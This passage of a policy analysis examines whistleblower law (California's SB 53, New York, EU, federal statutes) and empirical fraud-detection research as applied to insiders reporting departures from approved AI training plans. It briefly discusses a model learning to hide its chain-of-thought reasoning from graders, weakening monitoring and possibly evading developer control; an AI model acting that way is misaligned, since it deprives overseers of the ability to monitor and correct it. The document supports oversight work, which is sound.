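It is not yet clear how many employees the definition covers. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, notes that a broad reading would cover everyone in information security, because stolen weights are a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would cover only the people on the safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide. This matters for a training run because the engineer who configured a grader may know more about a breach of the grader rule than anyone on the safety team, yet not be covered under the narrow reading. A reviewer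 could ask the developer to state in writing which roles it regards as covered.

A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53. The employee can also report a catastrophic risk from the developer's work that puts the public in "specific and substantial danger", even if the company has broken no law. The statute sets a high bar for catastrophic risk. It must be foreseeable and material, and it must be a risk that the developer's work on a model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

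- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information that a model outputs if people can already find it elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the billion dollars. LawAI adds that several smaller incidents caused by the same model may not count either, because the harm has to come from one incident.

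The employee may take the report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, finds it unclear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority and whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The chapter does not expressly protect someone who goes to the press or posts online, even in an emergency.

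The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report, which is less than proof. An employee who draws a sensible but mistaken conclusion from a configuration file should still be protected, but one who passes on a rumour probably would not be.

#### The internal channel

Under rules in force since January 2026 (reproduced by FindLaw), large developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

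An employee needs only good faith to use this channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly on a hunch, lose their anonymity, and have no claim under the chapter if the company punished them. The law does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the person who made a report. If only two engineers knew what a grader could read, the company could easily narrow its search to them.

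The quarterly sharing of reports is still useful to a reviewer because it should leave a dated record of what the directors knew. A reviewer could require access to that record, with names removed, as a condition of approval.

#### If the company retaliates

Suppose a company dismisses an engineer a month after the engineer makes a report, and blames poor work. The engineer first has to show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. The company's much higher standard of proof matters because it holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

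The engineer can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case is pending, for example to stop the dismissal. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. An engineer who wins may recover legal fees.

Lawyers disagree about whether a whistleblower can also recover damages. According to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), the chapter limits relief to injunctions and fees, while LawAI expects a whistleblower who sues to be entitled to damages as well. Luskin considers the question open and expects litigation over it. The chapter makes its remedies cumulative with those in other state laws, which favours LawAI's reading,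 but an employee deciding now whether to report can't count on damages.

### The older protection for any employee

Section 1102.5 covers employees in every role. A data engineer, a recruiter or an accountant who has reasonable cause to believe that a developer has violated the law can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to a manager, or to a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for people who are not covered employees.

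For AI companies, the effect of SB 53 on section 1102.5 may matter more than the new chapter itself. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety framework had usually broken a promise but no law, so an employee who reported it had little legal protection. Now a large developer that ignores its framework breaks state law. For example, an OpenAI employee who went to the Attorney General with the same complaint The Midas Project made about missing risk tiers would have a good claim to protection. The employee needs only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law, even if the Attorney General later sides with the company.

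Smith (2026), in *California Labor Code section 1102.5*, explains that the section also protects an employee who refuses to do something illegal, so an engineer ordered to run an unlawful stage could refuse as well as report it. In 2023, the California Supreme Court decided in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* that a report counts even if the recipient already knows about the violation. An engineer who objects to the manager who ordered the stage therefore doesn't lose protection just because the manager already knew. CalChamber's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for employers, notes that courts also protect people whom the employer only suspects of reporting.

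### An engineer reports a forbidden stage

A hypothetical engineer at a large developer in San Francisco learns in March that the company ran an extra fine-tuning stage on papers about making viruses more dangerous, because a customer wanted a model that knew more virology. The plan's biology exclusion ruled this out. She has seen the job's configuration and the list of files.

Her position is strongest if the company promised in its published framework to keep such material out of training. The stage then violates the framework, and therefore SB 53. She can report the violation under section 1102.5 whatever her job is, and also under SB 53's chapter if she is a covered employee. She doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous.

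Developers write their own frameworks, though, so a company can avoid this result by promising very little. A reviewer can easily prevent this by approving the plan only if the framework includes a promise to follow approved plans and disclose departures. A departure would then usually be a violation of law, and every employee could report it under section 1102.5. The company could remove the promise later, but it would have to publish that material change and its reasons within 30 days. The compute cap may fit less easily than the other two clauses, because a framework is about catastrophic risk and the developer would have to explain how the cap helps control it.

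Even if the framework contains no such promise, the company may break the law by what it says later. Suppose in May it publishes a system card stating that the training data excluded the virology papers, or tells the reviewer so in a letter. If the point is material, SB 53 bans this as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and the ban has no exception for private letters. But if the letter's author honestly and reasonably believed the statement, the company may not have broken the law. The engineer would probably still have protection, because she has reasonable cause to believe the statement is unlawful and can't tell what its author knew. Once she has told the company about the stage, it will struggle to repeat the statement in good faith.

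If the company has made no promise and no false statement, she can rely only on the danger, and only if she is a covered employee. This argument has its best chance with virology, because the definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon and an outbreak could easily harm more than 50 people. The company would reply that the papers are public and that the definition excludes information available elsewhere. She could answer that a model which combines the papers, corrects a user's mistakes and suggests next steps provides something no library does. She might be right, but she would have to risk her career before any court had considered the argument.

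A specific and substantial danger is harder to show for the other two clauses. If the forbidden stage let graders read chains of thought, the model may have learned to hide its reasoning, which might weaken monitoring and might one day let the model evade control. Few lawyers would advise a client to call that danger specific and substantial. Exceeding the compute cap is even less dangerous by itself. For those clauses, the engineer needs to report a violation of law, which in practice means a broken promise in the framework or a false statement.

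| What the engineer has reasonable cause to believe | Covered employee | Other employee | Independent contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stage broke a promise in the published framework | SB 53 chapter and section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 | Probably no protection |
| The company made a materially false statement about the stage | SB 53 chapter and section 1102.5 | Section 1102.5 | Probably no protection |
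| The stage created a catastrophic danger, but broke no law | SB 53 chapter | No protection under either law | No protection under either law |
| The stage departed from the plan, with no violation and no such danger | No protection under either law | No protection under either law | No protection under either law |

An employee without protection under either law may have another claim. Luskin points out that California courts let people sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, and she thinks this route may be easier than SB 53's. But before reporting, an employee can be less certain of this protection than of protection under a statute that expressly covers the report.

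#### Who receives the report

The table assumes that the report goes to a recipient listed in the laws, which an outside reviewer may not be. Section 1102.5 and SB 53's chapter both protect a report made directly to a federal authority. If the reviewer is a state agency other than the Attorney General's office, section 1102.5 protects a report of a legal violation, but SB 53's chapter doesn't protect a report of danger alone. Neither law lists private auditors or nonprofits such as METR as recipients. An employee who emails a configuration file to one of these reviewers could lose the protection they would have had if they had sent the same file to the Attorney General.

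The Attorney General may share a covered employee's report with other state agencies, the governor, the legislature or the federal government, after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The law does not provide for sharing reports with a private reviewer, and it exempts them from public records requests. A private reviewer could therefore hear nothing about a run that an employee had reported months earlier. To receive reports directly, the reviewer would need a contract in which the developer agrees to let staff talk to the reviewer and not to punish them for doing so.

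Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about reports from covered employees. The publication does not have to include reports that other employees make under section 1102.5, so readers could infer little from a low number about what the rest of the staff had reported.

### A contractor reports the same stage

The chapter in SB 53 and section 1102.5 cover only employees. Contractors do a lot of the work on which a reviewer might want testimony, including data preparation, attempts to make models misbehave, and safety evaluations. If a freelancer who prepared the virology files reports the stage to the Attorney General and the developer ends the contract, the freelancer may have no claim under either law, even if the report is right about the violation.

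Some contractors could argue that they are covered. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are an employee. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, agree that a good lawyer could argue this for certain contractors. Someone who works through a staffing agency is in a better position than a freelancer because the agency is their employer. CalChamber notes that a company that uses agency workers can also be liable under the whistleblower law.

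Staff at an outside evaluator work for the evaluator, not the developer. Ganz and Koch say that the legislature cut protection for evaluation organisations at the last minute, and that developers can use non-disclosure agreements to stop these organisations from going to a regulator or the public. They think evaluators are best placed to oversee models, because evaluators don't face the same conflicting incentives as developers' own staff. A reviewer that relies on evaluators should check their contracts for such agreements before treating their silence as reassuring.

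California's protection also depends on an employment contract under California law, so it would normally not reach Google DeepMind's staff in London.

### How good is the law?

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions that the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, made to satisfy opponents. He dropped protection for contractors and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a sponsor of the bill, told the San Francisco Public Press that companies worried about leaks of trade secrets and about insiders using the protections unfairly. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable for training runs, but the law already addresses much of it by sending reports to public officials and keeping them out of public records. It also isn't obvious why a contractor's report to the Attorney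 General would threaten a secret more than an employee's would.

LawAI calls the result a partial success. It welcomes the wider range of things employees can report, but objects to the exclusion of contractors and the weak penalties. Penalties of up to $1 million apply to false statements and breaches of the framework, but not to retaliation, for which the Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 per violation. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in that much in about ten minutes. The fine isn't the only deterrent, because a lawsuit could cost the company far more, but the employee has to bring it.

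LawAI also complains that the external channels have no confidentiality requirement. That seems too strong, because the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which covered employees may use, must keep the caller's identity confidential during its initial review, according to the Assembly committee's summary of existing law. This protection is weak, since it covers only that stage.

The Public Press goes further and argues that the law gives a misleading impression of broad protection. It says the law protects employees only after someone has died or been injured, or if they can predict a catastrophe. This partly misreads the statute. Three of the four critical safety incidents do involve harm, but that list defines which employees are covered, not what they may report. A covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt, and any employee can report a false statement or a breach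 of the framework even if it has hurt nobody. Luskin makes a similar mistake when she treats the list as a test that a report must meet. Both critics have a stronger case about the catastrophic threshold, which requires an employee to estimate the size of a disaster that has never happened.

Wiener's main defence of the law is that it protects reports about unsafe practices that may break no law, which he called a bold new step. This protection is new for California's AI companies, since section 1102.5 covers only violations, but the Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protect employees and contractors who report hazards.

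Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, written while the bill was pending, makes the opposite complaint, calling the chapter a "layoff shield" because an employee facing dismissal could file a weak claim and quickly get an order that freezes the decision for months. It also warns that the quarterly summaries would give lawyers records to use in suing directors. The final law lets companies discipline employees for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim, but it keeps the low standard for temporary orders, which someone will probably abuse. The quarterly records are close to what a reviewer would want, because they make it hard for directors to deny what they knew.

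Protection also depends on whether anyone competent reads the report. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. This result calls for caution because Ganz and Koch do not say how many people answered, and the Initiative exists to support whistleblowers. Still, most officials would need some time to understand why it matters that a grader read a chain of thought. Ganz and Koch report that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert.

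### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to disclose safety measures and report incidents. The Attorney General enforces it, and IRMI notes that private parties cannot sue under it. The state relies on its existing general whistleblower law, which protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. According to LawAI, that law covers contractors and has no 50-person threshold. Without proof of a violation, the engineer and the contractor in the example would both have a better case in New York.

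On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James also urged workers to tell the state about dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). A law firm's summary on Mondaq describes a secure portal for confidential complaints. Two months later, James announced a unit to enforce the state's AI laws. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) describes the unit as apparently the first of its kind in the country. Her office was still recruiting lawyers for it in late November.

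Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) describes it as based on the California and New York laws, with some additional requirements. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) says the three laws have created a de facto national standard for reporting on safety and incidents. Whistleblower rights, however, still differ enough between California and New York that the same report could be protected in one state but not the other.

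In the European Union, the AI Office, which supervises the most capable general-purpose models, has opened its own whistleblowing channel. The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees, and LawAI notes that it extends to family members, which would matter in San Francisco, where couples often both work in AI. Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might turn to the European office if they find no expert office at home. This would be risky because the AI Office is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority under SB 53, and European law may do little for someone fired in California.

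### Federal law and the model from finance

No federal whistleblower law specifically covers AI training. Senator Chuck Grassley proposed one, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. Luskin says it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount. It would also void agreements that force whistleblowers into private arbitration; SB 53 permits such agreements. The Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026) described Congress as inactive on AI in October. If the bill doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

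The older model is section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. It forbids public companies and their contractors to retaliate against employees who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of securities rules. The employee must reasonably believe the conduct is a violation and may report it to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress. An employee who suffers retaliation must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days and can win reinstatement, back pay with interest and compensation for other losses. An engineer at Google could use section 806 only by connecting the virology stage to something like a false statement to shareholders.

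The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added financial rewards for whistleblowers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects when they voluntarily provide original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. They can stay anonymous if they report through a lawyer. Whistleblowers can also get double back pay under the act if their company retaliates, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that only people who reported to the SEC before the retaliation qualify.

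SB 53 does not pay awards to whistleblowers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, an opinion piece, argues that workers will stay silent until they can recover what they lose by speaking up, though it also calls California's law the best that any state offers. The New York City Council is considering a proposal to give AI whistleblowers a share of fines. Such awards would have a limited effect under SB 53 because its largest penalty for one violation is $1 million. Even a 30% share would be $300,000, probably less than the equity that many senior researchers would risk by reporting.

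## How often do insiders report wrongdoing, and how often are they right?

Legal protection and rewards help a reviewer only if they change what employees do. AI companies have produced too few cases to measure that, so the evidence has to come from industries with longer records, mainly finance and nuclear power. A reviewer needs two figures from these industries. The detection rate is the share of real violations that a reporting channel reveals, and it determines how strongly a lack of reports suggests that there were no violations. The substantiation rate is the share of reports that an investigation finds wholly or partly correct, and it determines how seriously to take a report.

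### Who exposes fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds.

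That quarter is probably too optimistic for a training run, because most of these frauds were committed against the employer. Ninety per cent of the cases involved theft or misuse of the organisation's assets. Only 6% involved false financial statements, which are the closest match in the data to a false account of a training run. Management will usually welcome a report that a colleague is stealing from the company, but an employee who reports that the company misled its reviewer can't expect the same reception.

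*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009, published in the Journal of Finance in 2010) offers a closer comparison. It covers alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 by American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The economists started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits and removed smaller and foreign companies, dismissed suits, settlements under $3 million and other doubtful cases, which left 216. For each one, they read about 800 news articles to find out who set off the events that exposed the fraud.

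Employees were the first to expose the wrongdoing in 17% of the cases. Auditors were first in 10%, industry regulators and the media in 13% each, and the SEC in 7%. For Enron, the economists credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the well-known whistleblower, because its reporting came before her disclosure. They say they can't rule out that an employee's secret tip led to some of the cases they credit to others, so 17% may be too low.

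### Why 17% is not a detection rate

The study includes only frauds that somebody exposed, so that figure doesn't measure the chance that an employee will expose a fraud. Suppose 100 companies commit fraud, outsiders expose 25 of them and employees expose another five. Employees then account for five of the 30 known cases, or 17%, although they exposed only 5% of the frauds. If outsiders had exposed only five, employees would account for half of the known cases while still exposing only 5% of the frauds.

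To calculate a detection rate, a researcher needs to know how many frauds nobody found. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated this using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American public companies in 2001. When Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its clients had to find new auditors, and journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) had reason to examine the clients' accounts closely. Frauds that these companies had begun before the collapse became much more likely to be discovered.

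The calculation is simple. Let f be the share of companies committing fraud and d the chance that ordinary scrutiny catches one. Among companies with other auditors, the share caught is f × d. If the extra scrutiny catches every fraud at Andersen's former clients, the share caught there is just f. Dividing one by the other gives

d = (share caught at other companies) ÷ (share caught at former Andersen clients)

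This method works only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other auditors' clients. The economists checked eight measures of fraud and suspicious accounting for 1998 to 2000, and Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special attention had faded, and found no significant difference.

The main sample has 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The economists counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003.

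| Measure of misconduct | Cases found | Estimated chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor exposed | 21 | 29% |
| Restated accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud of all kinds | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting | 59 | 52% |

These figures imply that about 51 of the former Andersen clients (14.4%) restated their accounts, compared with about 117 of the others (4.9%), so the others' rate was 0.34 times that of the former Andersen clients. The estimate for auditor-exposed fraud is based on far fewer cases, about seven at former Andersen clients and 14 elsewhere.

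The economists' best estimate is 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). It pools the top two rows, where they think the extra scrutiny worked best. This is an upper bound because the scrutiny may have missed some frauds. If it caught only four in five at Andersen's former clients, the true figure would be about 27%. Most of the pooled cases are restatements, and nobody proved intent in any of the alleged frauds, so the estimate covers serious misreporting of all kinds. That makes it fairly well suited to reviewing training runs, where a departure from the plan counts whether or not it was intended.

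Combining the two studies gives a rough detection rate for employees. If a third of frauds are exposed, and employees are the first to expose 17% of those, employees expose about 6% of all frauds. Replacing the one-third with the 47% estimate for securities fraud of all kinds raises this to 8%. The samples and definitions don't match exactly, and hidden tips would raise the rate, but it would take many of them to bring it close to half. An employee's silence is therefore weak evidence that no fraud occurred.

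### How often reports hold up

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts allegations from workers, contractors and the public about the reactors and radioactive materials it licenses. According to the NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* for 2024, it received 261 allegations that year, most of them containing one to three concerns. Over the five years to 2024, it substantiated about 22% of reactor concerns and 47% of materials concerns. The yearly rate for reactors stayed between 18% and 26%. For materials, it reached 56% in 2023 and fell to 39% in 2024, when some concerns were still open.

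The gap between reactors and materials is probably due partly to how easy the concerns are to check. In recent years many of the materials concerns have been about online sales of products that contain radioactive material, such as gunsights, and an inspector can look at the listing. It's much harder to establish that a reactor supervisor pressured someone to skip a procedure.

Company hotline reports are substantiated about as often as those in the materials programme. In the 2025 benchmark from NAVEX, which runs reporting systems for thousands of employers, the median organisation substantiated a little under half of its reports. Most hotline reports are about how people treat each other at work, so this figure doesn't measure how often allegations about fraud or safety are substantiated.

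At the SEC, by contrast, very few tips end in a reward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) cites about 24,980 tips and similar submissions in the 2024 financial year and 47 people who received awards. The ratio, about 0.2%, doesn't measure how many tips were correct, because a correct tip can fall short of the conditions for an award, and cases usually take years. The number of tips does show how much sorting an open channel with large rewards needs. Critics cited in the paper say the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to do it.

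A concern that investigators fail to substantiate may still be true, since they may have found no records or the witnesses may have protected one another. For a training run, the specificity of the report will matter more than any industry's average substantiation rate. If an engineer names the grader, the job and the week, and the company kept the configuration, a reviewer with access can check the claim in an afternoon. A vague report that the team takes the plan lightly could remain unresolved after a month of interviews.

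### When a hotline is quiet

A company's assurance to a reviewer that its internal channel received no reports about the run is not necessarily reassuring, because companies with more internal reports tend to have fewer legal problems. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two accounting researchers, used NAVEX's records of more than a million internal reports at American public companies to compare how heavily employees used each system with what happened to the company afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

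More reports at these companies presumably mean that employees trust the system enough to use it, rather than that there is more misconduct, so managers hear about problems while they are still small. The study can't prove that the reports caused the better results, because a company that answers its hotline properly is probably well run in other ways. But it does undermine the claim that a lack of reports is a good sign. NAVEX's median is about 1.6 reports a year for every 100 employees, so a developer with 3,000 staff should expect nearly 50 reports a year on all subjects. If it received only three, a reviewer should worry that the hotline isn't working rather than take the low number as reassurance.

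Similarly, frauds in ACFE's cases lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting mechanism and 17 months at those without one. Median losses were $100,000 with a mechanism and $150,000 without. Here too, the organisations may differ in other ways.

When people at a reactor site bring a large number of allegations to the NRC, it treats this as a possible sign that workers have become afraid to raise problems with their managers. In 2024 it looked closely at two sites for this reason, Saint Lucie in Florida and Quad Cities in Illinois. It substantiated allegations that staff in Saint Lucie's operations department were afraid to speak up. A reviewer would therefore like to see that staff use the internal channel and rarely need the external one. If neither channel receives reports, the reviewer can't tell whether the company is careful or its staff are afraid to report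 problems.

A channel can also receive few reports because it deters wrongdoing. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee tested for this effect after the Dodd-Frank Act introduced the SEC's rewards. Some companies already faced a similar threat, because state pension funds owned their shares and state laws let insiders sue over fraud against the state. Dodd-Frank changed less for those companies, so they served as the comparison group. Berger and Lee estimated that the rewards reduced the likelihood of accounting fraud at the other companies by 12% to 22% relative to that group.

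A deterrent effect of that size is valuable, and counting tips would not reveal it. But it came from a programme with financial rewards, which SB 53 does not offer. Protection without such rewards has a weaker record. The Dyck study of who exposes fraud found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for employees affected how many frauds they exposed, while the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

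The same study also provides some evidence on whether rewards increase reporting. Under the federal False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Such cases are much more common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the known frauds there and 14% in other industries, and the difference remained after controlling for other industry features. Successful claimants collected $46.7 million on average. The percentages are again shares of detected frauds, so part of the gap could arise because outsiders are worse at spotting healthcare fraud. But in the experiments that Beri and Baker cite, people also reported more when they stood to be paid, although the results were mixed on whether money weakens moral motives.

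### What keeps people quiet

Stock options can discourage employees from reporting wrongdoing, even if no one has signed an agreement to stay silent. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal found that companies granted more options to rank-and-file employees, meaning everyone below the top executives, while they were misreporting their accounts. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more of these options were less likely to face a whistleblower. An option is worth something only if the share price rises, and a scandal usually makes it fall, so employees who hold options have a reason to delay reporting. They have this reason whether managers granted the options to keep people quiet or had other reasons to be generous with shares they knew to be overpriced.

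Employees have good reason to fear punishment for reporting wrongdoing. In 45% of the employee cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, the whistleblower did not come forward by name. Of those who did, 82% alleged that they were fired, quit under pressure or lost significant responsibilities. These are the whistleblowers' own accounts, and their employers would dispute some of them. Employees who stayed silent may have expected even worse, since the figures cover only those who decided that speaking was worth it.

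The law has often failed to repair the damage done by retaliation. Richard Moberly, a law professor, examined more than 700 decisions from the first three years of section 806, the part of Sarbanes-Oxley that forbids retaliation. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the initial investigation by the Labor Department and 6.5% of appeals to its administrative judges. Settlements do not count as wins in these figures. Moberly found that officials often rejected complaints on legal grounds, such as a missed deadline (then 90 days, now 180), before considering why the employer had acted.

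Retaliation complaints are also the largest category at the NRC. Only 41% of those about reactors in 2024 passed its initial test, meaning that the alleged facts would amount to retaliation if true. By the end of April 2025, the NRC had substantiated none of the 2024 complaints, though most of those that merited investigation were still open. Of the few it had closed after they passed the test, 83% ended because the worker withdrew.

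In February 2024 the US Supreme Court made section 806 easier to use. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his published research reflected his own views. UBS dismissed him after he complained that colleagues on the trading side were pressing him to slant it. A jury awarded him about $900,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not told the jury that Murray had to prove retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. An employee need only show that the report contributed to the dismissal, and the burden of proof then shifts to the employer.

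SB 53 uses much the same two steps, so the decision may guide California judges, although it doesn't bind them on state law. Under this approach, an engineer doesn't have to prove a manager's intent, which is one of the hardest things to prove, but the process can still take years. UBS dismissed Murray in 2012, and in 2025 the appeals court threw out his verdict again, this time over a different phrase in the jury instructions.

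### Thirty famous whistleblowers

Beri and Baker studied what motivates whistleblowers, so that governments could design an office to receive reports about AI. They randomly selected 30 cases from 1970 onwards from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American charity. The selected cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, going through interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields. Where they could not tell whether some cases had a feature, they give a range. The lower figure assumes that none of those cases had it, and the upper figure assumes that all of them did.

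| Feature | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 90% |
| Had at least some moral motive | At least 87% |
| Had a grudge among the motives | At least 33% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Made the first report within a year of discovery | At least 67% |
| Made the first report to an outside party | 50% |
| Made the last report to an outside party | At least 83% |
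| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Received death threats | 13–23% |
| Suffered damage to their career | 43–57% |

The wrongdoing was ongoing in 80% of cases. In the 19 ongoing cases with a known end, it lasted a median of about three years. The mean was about seven years because two cases lasted 26 and 38 years. If reports about training runs took about this long to arrive, the model would have been on sale for years, and perhaps retired, before the reviewer heard. The typical fraud in ACFE's data lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, which is shorter but still too long to inform a decision about release.

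Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but nearly all eventually reported outside it. Many had presumably told their managers and seen nothing done. Doubt that anyone would act discouraged at least 40% of them, about as many as fear of retaliation did. An outside reviewer could help reduce this doubt with little effort by telling staff what happened to earlier reports.

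All 30 reports succeeded, which limits what we can conclude from them. The lists leave out people who reported and were permanently ignored, and people who saw the same thing and said nothing. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to compensate by noting what the whistleblowers' colleagues had done, but they found too little to publish. The dataset therefore can't show how often insiders report or whether moral motives cause them to. If 87% of the silent colleagues were just as troubled by what they saw, then something other than morality determined who spoke, such as savings or a spouse with a job.

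Choosing famous cases distorts the other numbers as well. Beri and Baker think the low rate of anonymity is partly due to the lists, since a newspaper can tell a better story about a named person. The retaliation rate could be too high or too low. A dramatic dismissal helps make a case famous, which would push the rate up, but the lists omit people whom retaliation silenced completely, which would push it down. The lists also omit problems that a manager fixed quietly within a week. Even if the lists were a fair sample, 30 cases is so few that 17 cases of retaliation would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

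Even so, the retaliation figure agrees reasonably well with the allegations of retaliation in Dyck's fraud cases, which come from a different kind of sample. Beri and Baker also cite a study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers who could have received large rewards. The whistleblowers still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives, and half reported health problems caused by stress.

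### From company accounts to training runs

An estimated third of frauds come to light, and that rate depends heavily on outsiders. Public companies publish accounts every quarter, which auditors check and analysts examine. Short sellers can profit by exposing false accounts, and lawyers routinely sue when the share price drops. Training runs get almost none of this outside scrutiny, and the grader rule in the example plan gets none. The overall detection rate for training runs is therefore probably below a third. Employees would also account for a larger share of the violations that do come to light, but that wouldn't by itself mean they were more likely to report them.

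The small number of witnesses makes a report even less likely. Suppose each person who knows about a departure from the plan has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one reports is 92% if 50 people know, but about 10% if only two do. In practice the chances aren't independent, because colleagues share a boss and often a view of what is acceptable. Large groups have kept secrets for years. Volkswagen's engineers did so with emissions software, as did the staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme until a few defected.

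Much more money is at stake than in the studies of stock options. Beri and Baker mention a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that Meta offered some of his staff $100 million signing bonuses. Some AI insiders have still given up equity to speak, so money doesn't deter everyone. But Kokotajlo and the others who did so mostly spoke about gag clauses or the direction of the industry, while a reviewer needs to hear from the person who knows about one configuration file.

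The effect of having so few employers is less clear. Beri and Baker call the industry relatively tight-knit and expect serious social consequences for anyone who reports, and social pressure discouraged 47% to 77% of the whistleblowers in their sample. A researcher whom three or four companies won't hire has few places left to do frontier work. But these researchers are scarce, and a nonprofit evaluator or a government institute may be glad to hire them. An accountant who exposed a fraud in 2001 usually had no similar alternative.

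AI staff may also be more willing than accountants to speak up. Many took up the work because they worried about its risks, and the resignations of 2026 suggest that a good number still do. Whether this helps depends on how serious a departure from the approved plan looks to them. Anyone can see that inventing revenue is wrong, but letting a grader read a chain of thought may look like a technicality, especially to someone who has never read the plan.

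The whistleblower studies apply least well to accidents. At least 90% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, whereas apparently nobody had noticed the errors that exposed chains of thought at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Andersen study is a better guide to such errors because it measured what people find when they suddenly examine finished work more closely. OpenAI did the same on a small scale when it scanned its past training runs.

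## What would an executive swear to, and what happens if it is false?

A reviewer can't make an employee report a departure from the approved plan, but can refuse to accept a run until an executive certifies what happened in it. The best-known American precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires executives to certify their companies' financial reports.

### What executives sign for the accounts

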